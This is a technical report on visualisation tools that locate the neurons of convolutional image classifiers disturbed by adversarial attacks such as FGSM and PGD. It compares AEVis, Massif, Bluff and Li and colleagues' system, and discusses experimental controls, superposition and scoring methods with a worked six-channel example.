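# Visualising which neurons in a deep network are vulnerable to adversarial attacks

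## What an adversarial attack does to the neurons of a network

An adversarial attack on an image classifier is a small, deliberate alteration of an image that makes the classifier give a wrong answer. The altered image usually looks the same to a person, but the network might label a photograph of a panda as a monkey or an armadillo. Researchers have known about this weakness of deep neural networks for more than a decade, and much of their work on it measures only how many images an attack causes the network to misclassify and how many of these errors a defence prevents. To visualise the vulnerable neurons, researchers record how neurons inside the network respond to an image before and after the attack, identify the ones the attack affects most, and draw them so that a person can see where the error arose.

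Four systems for visualising how attacks affect neurons are the best documented. *Analyzing the Noise Robustness of Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2018) presented the oldest, AEVis, and a 2020 paper with the same title (Cao, Liu and colleagues) extended it. The designers of AEVis worked with the team that had won the attack contests at the NIPS 2017 machine learning conference. The team wanted to know why an image had fooled a network so that it could build better attacks and defences. Two tools from the Georgia Institute of Technology followed. *Massif* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) describes a prototype meant to help defenders choose which neurons to protect first, and *Bluff* (Das, Park and colleagues, 2020) presents a browser-based tool for both newcomers and specialists. *Visual Analytics of Neuron Vulnerability to Adversarial Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks*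 (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) presents the latest system, which is for machine learning experts who need to find a network's weak points.

### From pixels to class scores

All four systems deal with convolutional neural networks. A colour image enters such a network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. The first convolutional layer holds a set of filters, each a small grid of weights. The network lays a filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each pixel value by the weight over it, adds up the products, and moves on to the next patch. In many designs, a rectifier then replaces every negative result with zero. Once the filter has covered the whole image, the results form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. Its values are high wherever the image contains the pattern the filter detects. A layer with 64 filters produces 64 channels, and each filter in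 the next layer runs over all 64 together.

Channels in the early layers respond to colours, lines and curves. Later layers combine these, so a channel near the end of the network may respond to a cat's head or a car wheel.

The last part of the journey is simple arithmetic. In the network that Li and colleagues use as an illustration, the final convolutional layer turns an image of 224 by 224 pixels into 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions each. A pooling step reduces every channel to one number, its activation. A last layer, the dense layer, then computes a score for each class as a weighted sum of the 512 activations:

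score of a class = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅₁₂a₅₁₂

Here a₁ is the activation of channel 1 and w₁ is the class's weight for that channel. Each class has its own row of 512 weights. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one, and the class with the highest score is the network's answer.

Strictly speaking, a neuron is a single position in a single channel, and one layer can hold more than a million of them. But all the positions in a channel share the same filter weights, so they respond to the same pattern, each at its own place in the image. The experts who advised Liu and colleagues on AEVis routinely group neurons into channels, which cuts the number of units in a layer from millions to thousands. Bluff calls the channel itself a neuron, as do Li and colleagues, and this report does the same from here on. The drawback is that a single number per channel records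 how strong the response was but not where in the image it occurred.

### How an attack finds its alteration

The untouched photograph is the benign image and the altered one is the adversarial image. The source class is the class of the benign image, and the target class is the wrong class into which the attack moves it. In a targeted attack the attacker picks the target class in advance, while in an untargeted attack the attacker accepts any wrong class, and the target class is whichever one the network outputs. The margin is the score of the target class minus the score of the source class, and it measures the attack's progress. It is negative for a correctly classified image and rises above zero when the target class overtakes the source class.

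Every attack works under a limit on how much it can change the image, called the attack strength and written as epsilon (ε). Li and colleagues cap the change to each pixel value separately, at 8/255, which is eight of the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary digital image, up or down, or about 3% of the full range. Bluff instead caps the overall size of the alteration (the square root of the summed squared changes) and varies the cap from 0 to 0.5. The two kinds of epsilon have no common scale, so an attack at 0.5 in Bluff is not sixteen times as strong as one at 8/255 in Li and colleagues' system.

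The attacker needs to know whether to raise or lower each pixel's value, and can find out with the calculation engineers use to train the network. In training, engineers compute a loss, a number that is large when the network assigns the correct class a low probability. They then compute its gradient, which measures how much the loss would change if each weight rose slightly. An attacker who has a copy of the network calculates the gradient for the pixels instead, keeping the weights fixed.

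The fast gradient method does this once. The attacker computes the gradient of the loss for the source class, keeps only its sign at each pixel, and moves every pixel by the full epsilon in the direction that raises the loss. In the notation of the survey by Liu, Du and colleagues (2020), *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, slightly simplified, the alteration is

Δx = ε · sign(∇ₓJ)

where J is the loss and ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the pixels. For a targeted attack, J is the loss for the target class, and the attacker moves the pixels so as to lower it. The users of Massif study a targeted version of this attack. Its weak point is an assumption that the survey spells out: near the benign image, the network must behave roughly like a linear function. Over a step as long as the whole of epsilon this may not hold, and the direction that was best at the start may no longer be best halfway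 along.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) avoids the problem by taking small steps and recalculating the direction after each one. The usual form, which limits how much each pixel can change, is as follows.

1. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image, which at the start is the benign image or a point close to it.
2. Move every pixel a small step in the direction that its sign indicates.
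3. Bring any pixel that has strayed more than epsilon from its original value back to the limit. This is the "projection".
4. Repeat from the new image.

Li and colleagues take seven steps of 2/255 and limit the total change in each pixel to 8/255. A pixel that moves in the same direction every time reaches this limit at the fourth step. The last three steps change only pixels that have not reached the limit or whose gradient has since reversed.

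*Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports how much accuracy one defended network loses when an attack takes more steps. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, the network is 60.44% accurate under the one-step attack, 52.70% under 20 steps of PGD and 51.07% under 100 steps, so most of the additional loss occurs within the first 20 steps.

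A network without a defence may have no resistance at all. Li and colleagues attacked one that had correctly classified 8,200 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, and after seven steps of PGD it misclassified all of them. With the same settings on Places365, a collection of scenes in 365 classes, the attack caused errors on a little over 60% of the correctly classified images. The main remedy is adversarial training, in which engineers mix attacked images into the training data, but it is far from a complete defence. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) averaged the results of 30 adversarially trained models for ImageNet, the large collection of photographs on which most of this research relies. On average, they classify 73.12% of unaltered images correctly and 46.69% under AutoAttack, a standard battery of four attacks, at a strength of 4/255. For 98 CIFAR-10 models at 8/255, the averages are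 87.49% and 53.44%.

Those averages include models from as far back as 2018, and the best models do better. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, chose four strong adversarially trained ImageNet models, and the most robust of them falls from 79.7% to 62.3% under AutoAttack at 4/255. Even for this model, a change of four brightness levels undoes more than a fifth of its correct answers. The defence also lowers accuracy on ordinary images. On ImageNet, Bunzel puts the average loss at 8.5 percentage points compared with undefended networks of the same design. With this sort of loss in mind, the designers of AEVis argued in 2018 that knowing the few neurons at fault would let experts build narrower defences that sacrifice less accuracy.

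### Why a small change in the pixels becomes a large one inside

An attack works partly by adding up many small effects. Near the benign image, the shift in the margin is roughly the sum, over all pixel values, of each value's change times its gradient. An image of 224 by 224 pixels in three colours has 150,528 values. Suppose each has a gradient of only 0.001, too small for any single value to matter, and the attacker moves each by 4/255 in the direction that raises the margin. The margin then rises by 150,528 × 0.001 × 4/255, or about 2.4, which after softmax is a roughly tenfold increase in the odds of the target class against the source class. Random noise of the same size would typically shift the margin by only about 0.006, because its effects nearly cancel. This is why a network can classify grainy photographs correctly and still fail on an alteration that nobody can see.

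Every layer computes similar sums. A filter in the first layer covers only a few pixels, so its output barely changes. A filter in a later layer adds up many of these slightly changed outputs, and many of the changes push its sum in the same direction because the attacker chose the pixel changes to affect the final score. The rectifier can amplify the effect, since a slight change can switch on a neuron whose sum was just below zero or switch off one whose sum was just above it. The benign and adversarial images therefore produce nearly the same activity near the input and clearly different activity near the output. Much of the work on visualising this activity aims to find where the difference emerges.

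Cao and colleagues describe one such search. An attack had made ResNet-101, a 101-layer network, classify a panda's head as a guenon monkey. An expert used AEVis to trace the error backwards and found a sequence of errors that he likened to falling dominoes. In an early layer, a neuron that responds to boundaries between black and white responded to the outline of the panda's ear in the benign image but not in the adversarial one. Deeper in the network, a neuron for round black shapes, such as a panda's ears and eyes, then also failed to respond to the ear. Meanwhile, a neuron for animal eyes responded to a spot that the attack had altered in the same corner of the picture. Later neurons combined this "eye" with a dark strip between two lighter patches, which was already in the original photograph, and responded as they would to a monkey's face.

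This explanation is persuasive, but it concerns one image, and the expert inferred the causes from how much each neuron contributed to later ones, without switching any off to test the effect. There is also some reason to doubt that most attacks follow such a steady course. Cao and colleagues looked for a steady drift in 100 ImageNet classes. They compared the set of neurons that carried the adversarial image's prediction with the sets for the source and target images. They counted a case only if the adversarial set's distance from the source set, relative to its distance from the target set, grew through each of the last eight layers. Using the most similar target image for each adversarial one, they found this pattern in about 4% of cases. The test is strict, and their method of selecting neurons may miss some real drifts, but a gradual shift from one class to the other still seems to be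 one possible course of an attack rather than the usual one.

### What "vulnerable" can mean

The simplest definition of a vulnerable neuron is one whose activation changes a lot under attack. Bluff uses this definition. It compares each neuron's typical response to benign images with its typical response to attacked ones, and highlights the neurons with the largest rises and falls. The measure is easy to compute and applies to any layer, but it can mislead because a strong response need not affect the network's prediction. If a neuron in the last convolutional layer has a weight close to zero for both the source and the target class, its activation can double with almost no effect on the margin between them. The AEVis paper describes a related problem in an unattacked photograph of a Shetland sheepdog with a ball. The most active neuron was one that responds to balls, which is of little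 use for recognising a sheepdog.

In Massif, Das and colleagues run the attack at several strengths and rate a neuron as more vulnerable if its activation changes greatly even when the attack is weak, reasoning that an attacker can manipulate it with little effort. This ranking can differ from one based only on the size of the change, because a neuron that jumps at a low strength may then level off and be overtaken by one that responds only at a high strength. In Bluff, the same research group found that the neurons involved can also change with the strength. When they attacked pictures of diamondback snakes so that the network would call them vine snakes, 28 of the most active neurons at a strength of 0.1 were attack-only neurons, meaning that they mattered for the adversarial images but for neither kind of snake. At a strength of 0.5 there were 9. A list of vulnerable neurons made at one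 strength may therefore be unreliable at another.

Li and colleagues instead measure how far the change in a neuron moves the prediction. One of their measures multiplies each activation in the last convolutional layer by its weight for the class, so a highly active neuron with a negligible weight ranks low. Another finds the image regions where adversarial pixels do the most harm to the prediction and ranks neurons higher if they respond to those regions. The two measures can give different results. In a picture of a cat that the attacked network classified as a dog, neuron 403 was among the top 25 by region, although its activation times weight had hardly changed. It responded to the cat's face in the benign image and to its feet in the adversarial one.

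AEVis does not fit any of these meanings exactly, but it is closest to the one about the prediction. For each image, it looks for the datapath, the smallest set of neurons sufficient to preserve the network's prediction. The datapath shows which neurons the prediction depends on, but a neuron can be essential to the prediction "panda" without being easy to disturb. To find the disturbance, the expert has to compare the datapaths of the benign and adversarial images and then look at how the activations differ between them.

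## Choosing the attack, the images and the units to record

Before ranking or drawing any neurons, a researcher must choose an attack, a set of images and the parts of the network to record. Each choice affects which neurons appear in the visualisation, and the four systems differ in these choices.

| System | Network | Attack | Attack strength | Images behind one picture | Neurons recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
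| AEVis | ResNet-101 | Untargeted, iterative fast gradient method with momentum | Not stated | A benign image, its adversarial version and one image of the target class | Channels throughout the network |
| Massif | InceptionV1 | Targeted fast gradient method | Up to 3.5, type of limit not stated | Images of one class, number not stated | Channels in several layers |
| Bluff | InceptionV1 | Targeted PGD | Ten strengths, up to 0.5 for the whole image | More than 900 adversarial images for a class | Channels in nine layers |
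| Li and colleagues | ResNet18 and a wide ResNet18 | Untargeted PGD, 7 steps of 2/255 | 8/255 for each pixel value | One benign image and its adversarial version, then others like them | Channels in the last convolutional layer |

### The attack

A targeted attack suits a question about two particular classes. Bluff's users can pick ambulances and street signs, for example, and see how the attack turns one into the other. An untargeted attack often ends in a class similar to the source class. Li and colleagues found that many cats became dogs and many operating rooms became clean rooms. Similar classes share many features, so a visualisation of an untargeted attack will probably show more neurons common to both classes and fewer specific to one.

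An untargeted attack also spreads the images unevenly across the target classes. Li and colleagues sort their adversarial images into a grid by source and target class. For Places365, the full grid would have more than 130,000 cells for 12,298 images, so they keep the ten source classes with the most misclassified images and the ten most common target classes among those images. The user therefore explores the scenes on which the attack works best.

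The choice of attack also affects how disturbed each layer looks. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, compared the one-step fast gradient method with PGD by counting the internal features active for each image, which they extracted with sparse autoencoders (explained below). In the last stage of the network, an average of 126 features were active for benign images, 128 under the one-step attack and 351 under PGD. In the first layer, the one-step attack had the larger effect, with 46 active features against 40 under PGD and 36 without an attack. A picture of the deep layers could therefore look almost normal under the one-step attack even if PGD severely disturbs them. Massif uses a one-step attack, so a Massif-style analysis is worth repeating with PGD, although Massif records channels rather than these features and the result may not carry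 over exactly.

An attack strength is hard to interpret without the norm, which is the rule for measuring the size of the change, and the scale of the pixel values. Li and colleagues use an L∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value, and Bluff uses an L2 norm, which limits the change to the image as a whole. Das and colleagues set a maximum of 3.5 for Massif but state neither the norm nor the scale. If 3.5 is the limit for each value, the change would be barely visible on a scale from 0 to 255, but on a scale from 0 to 1 the attacker could replace the whole picture. If it is an L2 limit on the 0-to-1 scale, a change spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image could alter each value by about 2.3 levels on the 0-to-255 scale.

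If Bluff's pixel values run from 0 to 1, the same arithmetic gives only a third of a brightness level for its strongest attack. An ordinary image file stores whole brightness levels, so saving an adversarial image in one could round away much of the alteration. Saving the exact numbers is safer.

Running the attack at a series of strengths, rather than just one, shows which neurons respond first and which respond only to stronger attacks. The series should include a strength of zero, as Bluff's does, because any difference between the "benign" and "attacked" activations at zero must come from a mistake in the processing.

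### One pair of images or hundreds

For the AEVis case study, Cao and colleagues attacked 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 contest and scored each result for how obviously adversarial it was. The expert chose two misclassified images with medium scores, a panda labelled a monkey and a cannon labelled a racket, because he expected the less obvious cases to contain subtle changes with a large effect. To see why the network mistook the panda for a monkey, he supplied ten photographs of guenon monkeys, and the system selected the one whose datapath was most like that of the adversarial panda. This selection helps an expert find where the two datapaths converge, but it also makes convergence more likely to appear. Comparing the panda with a randomly chosen guenon would show how much of the convergence depends on the selection.

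Li and colleagues also start from extreme cases. Their cat image needed the smallest alteration of all the cat images misclassified as dogs, and their operating room image had the largest change in its predicted probabilities. They then check whether the chosen neuron behaves the same way in other images attacked with the same method. This check is useful, but a random sample would be a stronger test, because the system picks those images for how strongly they excite the neuron or how confidently the network classifies them.

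In Bluff, Das and colleagues summarise hundreds of images by taking the median activation of each neuron, so one odd image cannot dominate the summary. But the median can hide an effect that occurs in only a minority of images. If an attack activates a neuron in 40% of the images and leaves it at zero in the rest, the median stays at zero. A researcher can reduce both risks by using hundreds of images to find the neurons and then inspecting a few random image pairs.

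For either approach, the researcher also needs benign images of the target class. Without them, the researcher can't distinguish a neuron that only the attack activates from one that any real image of the target class would activate. AEVis and Bluff include them, but Massif compares only the original images with their attacked versions.

### What happens when only successful attacks count

Most researchers discard images on which the attack fails, since there is no error to explain. Li and colleagues first drop every image that the network already misclassifies, then every image on which the attack fails. On CIFAR-10 the second filter removes nothing, because the attack succeeds on all 8,200 images that pass the first. On Places365 they keep 12,298 of 36,500 images, about a third. They give the number left after the first filter as both 19,745 and 19,475, presumably because two digits were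 swapped, so the attack's success rate is either 62.3% or 63.1%. Either way, the attack failed on more than 7,000 images, which never appear in the tool. These could show which neurons stay steady when an attack fails, or which ones change a lot without causing an error.

The filter is a bigger problem when a researcher compares attack strengths. A weak attack succeeds mainly on images whose margin was already close to zero, while a strong attack also succeeds on many harder ones. Bluff keeps only the images on which the attack succeeded at each strength, so comparing two strengths also means comparing different sets of images.

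Bluff measures a neuron's change by subtracting its median activation for benign images of the class from its median for the successfully attacked ones. Because Bluff doesn't match each image to its own attacked version, it can also show a change in a neuron that the attack doesn't affect. Suppose 20 of 100 snake photographs have a blue background, and a neuron that responds to blue has an activation of 8 on those 20 and 1 on the others. If a weak attack doesn't affect this neuron and succeeds only on the blue photographs, the benign median is 1 and the attacked median is 8, so the neuron's activation seems to have risen by 7. If a strong attack also doesn't affect the neuron but succeeds on all 100 photographs, the attacked median is 1 and the apparent rise disappears.

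There is no evidence that this happened in Bluff, but the design does not rule it out, and it could partly explain why more attack-only neurons appeared under weak attacks. Knowing how many images the attack fooled at each strength would help to settle this, but Das and colleagues do not report it.

Calculating the change for each image separately and then taking the median fixes the problem with the blue neuron, because every change in the example is then zero. To compare attack strengths, the researcher can keep only the images on which the attack succeeds at every strength shown. These images are easy to attack, however, so it is worth redrawing the picture from all the attacked images, including the failures, and printing the success rate for each strength beside it.

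### Controls

Some neurons respond to almost any disturbance. To identify them, a researcher can add random noise of the same size as the attack. Under an L∞ limit, the researcher moves every pixel value up or down by epsilon at random. Under an L2 limit, the researcher draws a random pattern and scales it to the size of the actual alteration. If a neuron changes as much under noise as under attack, it is sensitive to grain in the image, and its response may have little to do with the attack.

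Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, used a random baseline to test a theory about the direction an attack should take. They trained small linear networks for which they could calculate the best alteration exactly, then compared it with the one PGD found. The cosine similarity between the two, which is 1 for identical directions, averaged between 0.92 and 0.97 depending on the size of the network. For random directions it was 0.00, so PGD's close match could not have been due to chance.

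Using a second attack helps to distinguish a weakness in the network from an effect specific to one attack method. Li and colleagues note that their system works with any attack, but they demonstrate it only with PGD. In *Understanding the Robustness of Graph Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2024) study networks that classify data made of linked points, such as accounts on a social platform. They use a targeted attack, an untargeted attack and random changes to the links. A neuron that appears vulnerable under two quite different attacks, but not under random changes, is a much better candidate for closer study than one found with a single attack.

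The third control is an adversarially trained network. If the highlighted neurons reflect the original network's weakness, the same attack should disturb this network less. Das and colleagues left this comparison for future work on Bluff. Channel 403 in one network has no particular relation to channel 403 in another, so the researcher has to compare summaries, such as the average change in each layer, or match channels by what they respond to. The attack will also succeed on fewer images, so both visualisations should use either the images on which it fools both networks or all the attacked images.

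### One layer or many

Li and colleagues record only the last convolutional layer because its neurons respond to recognisable objects and parts of objects, and because it feeds directly into the dense layer, which makes each neuron's effect on the class scores easy to calculate. This choice also means the method hardly depends on how the rest of the network works. However, the user sees the error only after it has developed. For example, the black-and-white boundary neuron at the start of the panda's misclassification is in an early layer and would not appear.

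Bluff covers the nine mixed layers of InceptionV1, so it can show how benign and adversarial activity separate on the way to the output, but it also has to handle many more neurons and the connections between them. The last layer is enough for finding which neurons drive the final score, while a researcher who wants to find where the attack starts to take effect needs several layers.

It is better to save the full grid of each channel than a single number, whichever layers are recorded. Bluff keeps the highest value in the grid, and Li and colleagues use the pooled value to compare activations. Neither number would show a shift like that of neuron 403 from the cat's face to its feet. For 512 channels of 14 by 14 positions, the full grids take about 0.4 megabytes per image, or 360 megabytes for 900 images, which is manageable for one layer.

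### When several features share a neuron

All four systems treat a channel as a detector for something a person can name. Das and colleagues acknowledge in the Bluff paper that some neurons detect several unrelated things. One explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Each feature is then a pattern of activity across many neurons, and each neuron helps represent many features.

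Overlapping patterns interfere with one another. If feature i has strength aᵢ and pattern vᵢ, the network's reading of feature j is

reading of j = aⱼ + the sum of aᵢ(vᵢ · vⱼ) over all other features i

The product vᵢ · vⱼ measures how much the patterns vᵢ and vⱼ overlap, and is zero when they are at right angles. Few features are active on an ordinary image, so their overlaps add little to the reading of any other feature, but an attacker can activate many at once. If 50 features each overlap the target feature by 0.05 and the attacker raises each by 0.2, the target's reading rises by 50 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.5, even though nothing in the image resembles the target feature.

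*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) linked this effect to adversarial attacks in very small networks, where vulnerability closely followed the amount of superposition. The paper left open how much of the problem superposition explains in practice. Gorton and Lewis studied similar networks, which compress 100 features into 20 neurons and then reconstruct them. They increased superposition by making the features rarer in the training data, and the networks generally became easier to attack, except for one dip in vulnerability where features pair up in opposite directions. In the reverse test, they found that adversarial training reduced superposition.

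Gorton and Lewis could not change superposition directly in an image classifier, so they took networks with different amounts of adversarial training and fitted a sparse autoencoder to each. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that learns to rebuild a layer's activations from a long list of features while using only a few at a time. The more robust the classifier, the more accurately the autoencoder rebuilt its activations, which they interpret as a sign of less superposition.

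That last step is the weakest, because activations that vary in fewer directions may also be easier to rebuild, and Stevinson and colleagues found that compressing a network's activity into fewer directions can increase interference. It is also unclear which network Gorton and Lewis used. They name ResNet18, but the layer widths they list, from 256 to 2,048 channels, are those of the larger ResNet-50.

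Stevinson and colleagues tested the idea in vision transformers, networks that cut an image into patches and exchange information between them. They passed the network's activity through a narrow layer just before the class scores, then used the overlaps between classes to predict how an attack would shift the scores of classes other than the source and target. An attack that changed the classification from truck to car, for example, also lowered the score for horse and raised the score for ship. For the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the correlation between predicted and actual shifts was 0.89 with a layer two neurons wide and 0.16 with one ten neurons wide. The two-neuron layer, which gave the strongest correlation, also cut accuracy on benign images from 89.3% to 58.7%. Without a narrow layer, the correlation ranged from 0.14 to 0.79 and was highest with strong weight decay, a common training penalty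 on large weights.

Superposition can therefore make a network vulnerable, but how much it contributes to the vulnerability of ordinary classifiers is still uncertain. In a visualisation, a highlighted channel labelled "blue bird" may have changed only because another feature it represents changed.

### Units in a transformer

In a transformer, the units to record can be layers, neurons or attention heads, which move information between patches. The transformer that Stevinson and colleagues trained has 12 layers, each with six attention heads and 1,536 neurons in its main processing block.

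The 18,432 neurons are the closest equivalent of channels, since each has one activation per patch. A researcher can record their activations without training anything, but superposition makes the neurons' labels unreliable. The 72 attention heads are few enough to draw on one screen, and they can show where an attack changes the flow of information across the image. But they are little help in identifying that information, because each head can carry many features at once.

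Features from a sparse autoencoder are usually easier to name, which is why attribution graphs of language models are built around similar learned features. However, an autoencoder trained on ordinary images may reconstruct adversarial activity badly, and it could miss the part that causes the misclassification. The researcher should therefore measure the reconstruction error on benign and adversarial images separately. A TopK autoencoder also cannot show that an attack activates more features, because it always keeps a fixed number of them.

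A sensible order is to use the heads to locate the disturbance, examine the autoencoder features there, and then check the result against the raw neurons.

### What to record

Another person can redraw the picture only with the following details.

- The exact network and the source of its weights, its accuracy on benign images, and any adversarial training.
- The image size, the scale of the pixel values, and any normalisation, including whether the attack limit applies before or after it.
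- The attack method and software version, the target class if there is one, the norm, every strength, the number and size of the steps, and the random seed. Stevinson and colleagues, for example, report 50 steps of a quarter of epsilon and five restarts, meaning fresh attempts from new starting points.
- The file names of the images and the rule for choosing them, with the number left after each filter and the success rate at each strength.
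- The adversarial images themselves, as unrounded numbers.
- The results for random noise and for any second attack or second network, from the same images where possible.
- The name of each layer, whether the values come from before or after the rectifier, and how each grid became a single number.
- For sparse autoencoders, the type, the number of features, the training images and the rebuilding error.
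- How the values from many images became one, and the cut-off that decided which neurons to draw.

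## Scoring how vulnerable each neuron is

The last convolutional layer of a network can have 512 neurons, too many to inspect one by one for every attack. A vulnerability score reduces the recorded activations to one number per neuron, so researchers can rank the neurons and inspect the most vulnerable first. Because "vulnerable" has several meanings, a neuron can rank first under one score and near the bottom under another.

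### A network with six neurons

A small invented network makes the differences easy to check by hand. Its last convolutional layer has six channels, A to F. The table gives each channel's typical activation on benign source-class images, on benign target-class images, and on source-class images after a weak attack and after a strong one. The last column gives the channel's weight in the margin, which is its target-class weight minus its source-class weight.

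| Channel | Source images | Target images | After the weak attack | After the strong attack | Weight in the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 1 | 7 | 2 | −0.4 |
| B | 6 | 1 | 2 | 1 | −0.2 |
| C | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 6 | 4 | 7 | +0.5 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 5 | 2 | +0.4 |
| F | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 | 0 |

The margin is the sum of each activation times its weight. For the source images it is

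8(−0.4) + 6(−0.2) + 7(0) + 1(0.5) + 1(0.4) + 2(0) = −3.5

so the network classifies them correctly. The same sum is +0.8 after the weak attack and +3.3 after the strong one, which means that both attacks succeed. For real images of the target class it is +2.8. The strong attack therefore makes the network favour the target class by more than a real target image does.

### How much the activation changes

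The simplest score is the difference in activation before and after the attack. As a formula, the version that Das and colleagues use in Bluff is

change = median peak over the successfully attacked images − median peak over the benign images

where the peak is the highest value anywhere in the channel's grid. A positive result means that the attack excites the neuron, and a negative one that it inhibits the neuron.

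In the six-channel example, the strong attack changes A by −6, D by +6 and F by +6, so the three tie for first. B follows with −5 and E with +1. But F has no weight in the margin, so it contributes nothing to the error. Under the weak attack, B (−4) and E (+4) tie for first, and F does not change.

Raw differences also favour neurons with already large activations. A neuron that goes from 100 to 110 outranks one that goes from 1 to 6, although the first change may lie well within that neuron's normal range. Dividing each change by the neuron's standard deviation over benign images corrects for this. If the standard deviations are 20 and 1, the changes become 0.5 and 5, so the second neuron ranks higher.

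Another problem is that the highest value in the grid depends on a single position. Suppose that no position in a grid of 14 by 14 exceeds 2, and the attack raises one of them from 2 to 10. The maximum rises by 8, but the average over the 196 positions rises by only 0.04. In a network that averages each channel before the dense layer, this hardly affects the class scores. A rise of 1 at every position would affect them about 25 times as much, yet it would look much smaller in Bluff.

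Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Interpreting and Improving Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Networks with Neuron Sensitivity*, avoid the maximum by comparing the two grids position by position. Their score, neuron sensitivity, is

sensitivity = average over image pairs of (1/P) · Σ |adversarial value − benign value|

where P is the number of positions in the grid and the sum runs over all of them. They then select the k neurons with the highest sensitivity in each layer. Pairing each image with its own attacked version also avoids the error in the earlier example of the blue backgrounds.

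The score also increases when a neuron's response moves to a different part of the image. For example, a grid of four positions might have the values 8, 0, 0, 0 on the benign image and 0, 0, 0, 8 on the adversarial one. The maximum is 8 and the average is 2 for both images, so Bluff's score would be zero, but the sensitivity is (8 + 0 + 0 + 8)/4 = 4. A neuron like Li and colleagues' number 403, whose response moved from a cat's face to its feet, should therefore score highly.

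The drawback is that absolute values never cancel. If noise shifts every position up or down by 0.1, the average activation hardly changes but the sensitivity is 0.1. The jump from 2 to 10 at one position in a grid of 196 gives a sensitivity of only 0.04. A channel with small changes everywhere can therefore outrank one with a large change in one place, which is why it is worth subtracting the sensitivity to random noise of the same size as the attack. The absolute value also doesn't show whether the attack raised or lowered the activation, so the researcher has to record the sign separately.

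Wu and colleagues extend the formula to graph neural networks, but in practice they compare the weights of two networks, one trained on the original graph and the other on the attacked graph. Most weights barely differ, and they conclude that the attack affects only a small portion of the neurons. Neuron sensitivity instead compares activations in a single network whose weights stay fixed. Two trained networks can also differ by chance, and training another network on the clean graph from a different random start would show by how much.

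### How weak an attack is enough

In Massif, Das and colleagues rank neurons by how weak an attack is enough to change them greatly, but they give no formula or cut-off for a "great" change. One way to make it exact is to choose a threshold τ and define

critical strength of a neuron = the smallest ε at which |activation at ε − activation at zero| ≥ τ

The neuron with the lowest critical strength is then the most vulnerable.

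The choice of τ strongly affects how vulnerable a neuron appears. With τ = 3 in the six-channel example, the weak attack is enough for B, D and E, while A and F need the strong one. With τ = 4, D also needs the strong attack. With τ = 5, no neuron reaches the threshold under the weak attack, and E never reaches it because its largest change is 4. E can therefore be rated among the most vulnerable neurons or not vulnerable at all, depending on a setting that a reader of the picture may never see. A defensible choice is to set τ for each neuron just above the change that random noise causes in it.

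The score does preserve information that a researcher would miss by testing only a strong attack. E rises from 1 to 5 under the weak attack but only to 2 under the strong one, so the strong attack alone would give the researcher reason to dismiss E. However, many neurons tie when the score uses only two strengths. Using more strengths, such as Bluff's ten, separates them better.

In Das and colleagues' scenario, a user decides to protect the easily changed neurons first because this seems more efficient. That makes sense only if those neurons also affect the prediction, which this score does not measure.

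### How far the change moves the margin

In the last convolutional layer, the researcher can calculate a neuron's effect on the prediction exactly:

effect on the margin = (weight for the target class − weight for the source class) × (adversarial activation − benign activation)

For A under the strong attack, this is −0.4 × (2 − 8) = +2.4. A supports the source class, so the fall in its activation pushes the margin towards the target class. The full results are below.

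| Channel | Change, weak attack | Effect on the margin, weak attack | Change, strong attack | Effect on the margin, strong attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −1 | +0.4 | −6 | +2.4 |
| B | −4 | +0.8 | −5 | +1.0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | +3 | +1.5 | +6 | +3.0 |
| E | +4 | +1.6 | +1 | +0.4 |
| F | 0 | 0 | +6 | 0 |

The three-way tie under the strong attack disappears. D now has the largest effect, at 3.0, followed by A at 2.4, B at 1.0 and E at 0.4. F has no effect. Under the weak attack, E has the largest effect, at 1.6, just ahead of D. B changes as much as E but has half the effect because its weight is half the size.

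The effects also sum to the change in the margin. Under the strong attack they total 6.8, the rise from −3.5 to +3.3, so D accounts for 44% of the error and A for 35%. Scores based on activation alone don't sum to this change, so even a long list of changed neurons doesn't show how much of the error they account for.

The sum is exact only if the activation is the pooled value that the dense layer receives, so it would not be exact with Bluff's maximum in a network that pools by averaging. Neurons in earlier layers have no fixed weight to the class scores, but a researcher can use the gradient of the margin with respect to the activation instead. This gives an approximation, because the gradient holds only near the benign image and a rectifier in a later layer may switch on or off as the activation changes. The researcher can measure the error by adding up the approximate effects over a layer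 and comparing the total with the real change in the margin. Avoiding the approximation requires changing the neuron and running the rest of the network again, which is a causal test rather than a score.

Zhang and colleagues use a related measure for the layer before the class scores. They multiply a neuron's activation on the adversarial image by its weight for the target class, and call the neurons with the highest products important. The product leaves out the benign activation and the weight for the source class. Suppose channel C has a weight of 0.6 for both classes, and D has 0.5 for the target class and none for the source class. After the strong attack, C contributes 7 × 0.6 = 4.2 to the target score and D contributes 7 × 0.5 = 3.5. C would rank as more important, even though it adds the same amount to the source score and the attack didn't change its activation.

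### Band gaps

Li and colleagues also use the weights of the dense layer, but they compare classes instead of single images because they found the resulting order of neurons more stable. For each neuron, they multiply the activation by the weight and compute a confidence interval for the product over many images of a class. The intervals of all 512 neurons form a band when plotted side by side. The benign class and the adversarial class each have a band, and a neuron's score is the gap between the two bands at that neuron.

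- If the adversarial band lies below the benign one, the gap is the top of the adversarial band minus the bottom of the benign band.
- If the adversarial band lies above the benign one, the gap is the bottom of the adversarial band minus the top of the benign band.
- If the bands overlap, the gap is zero.

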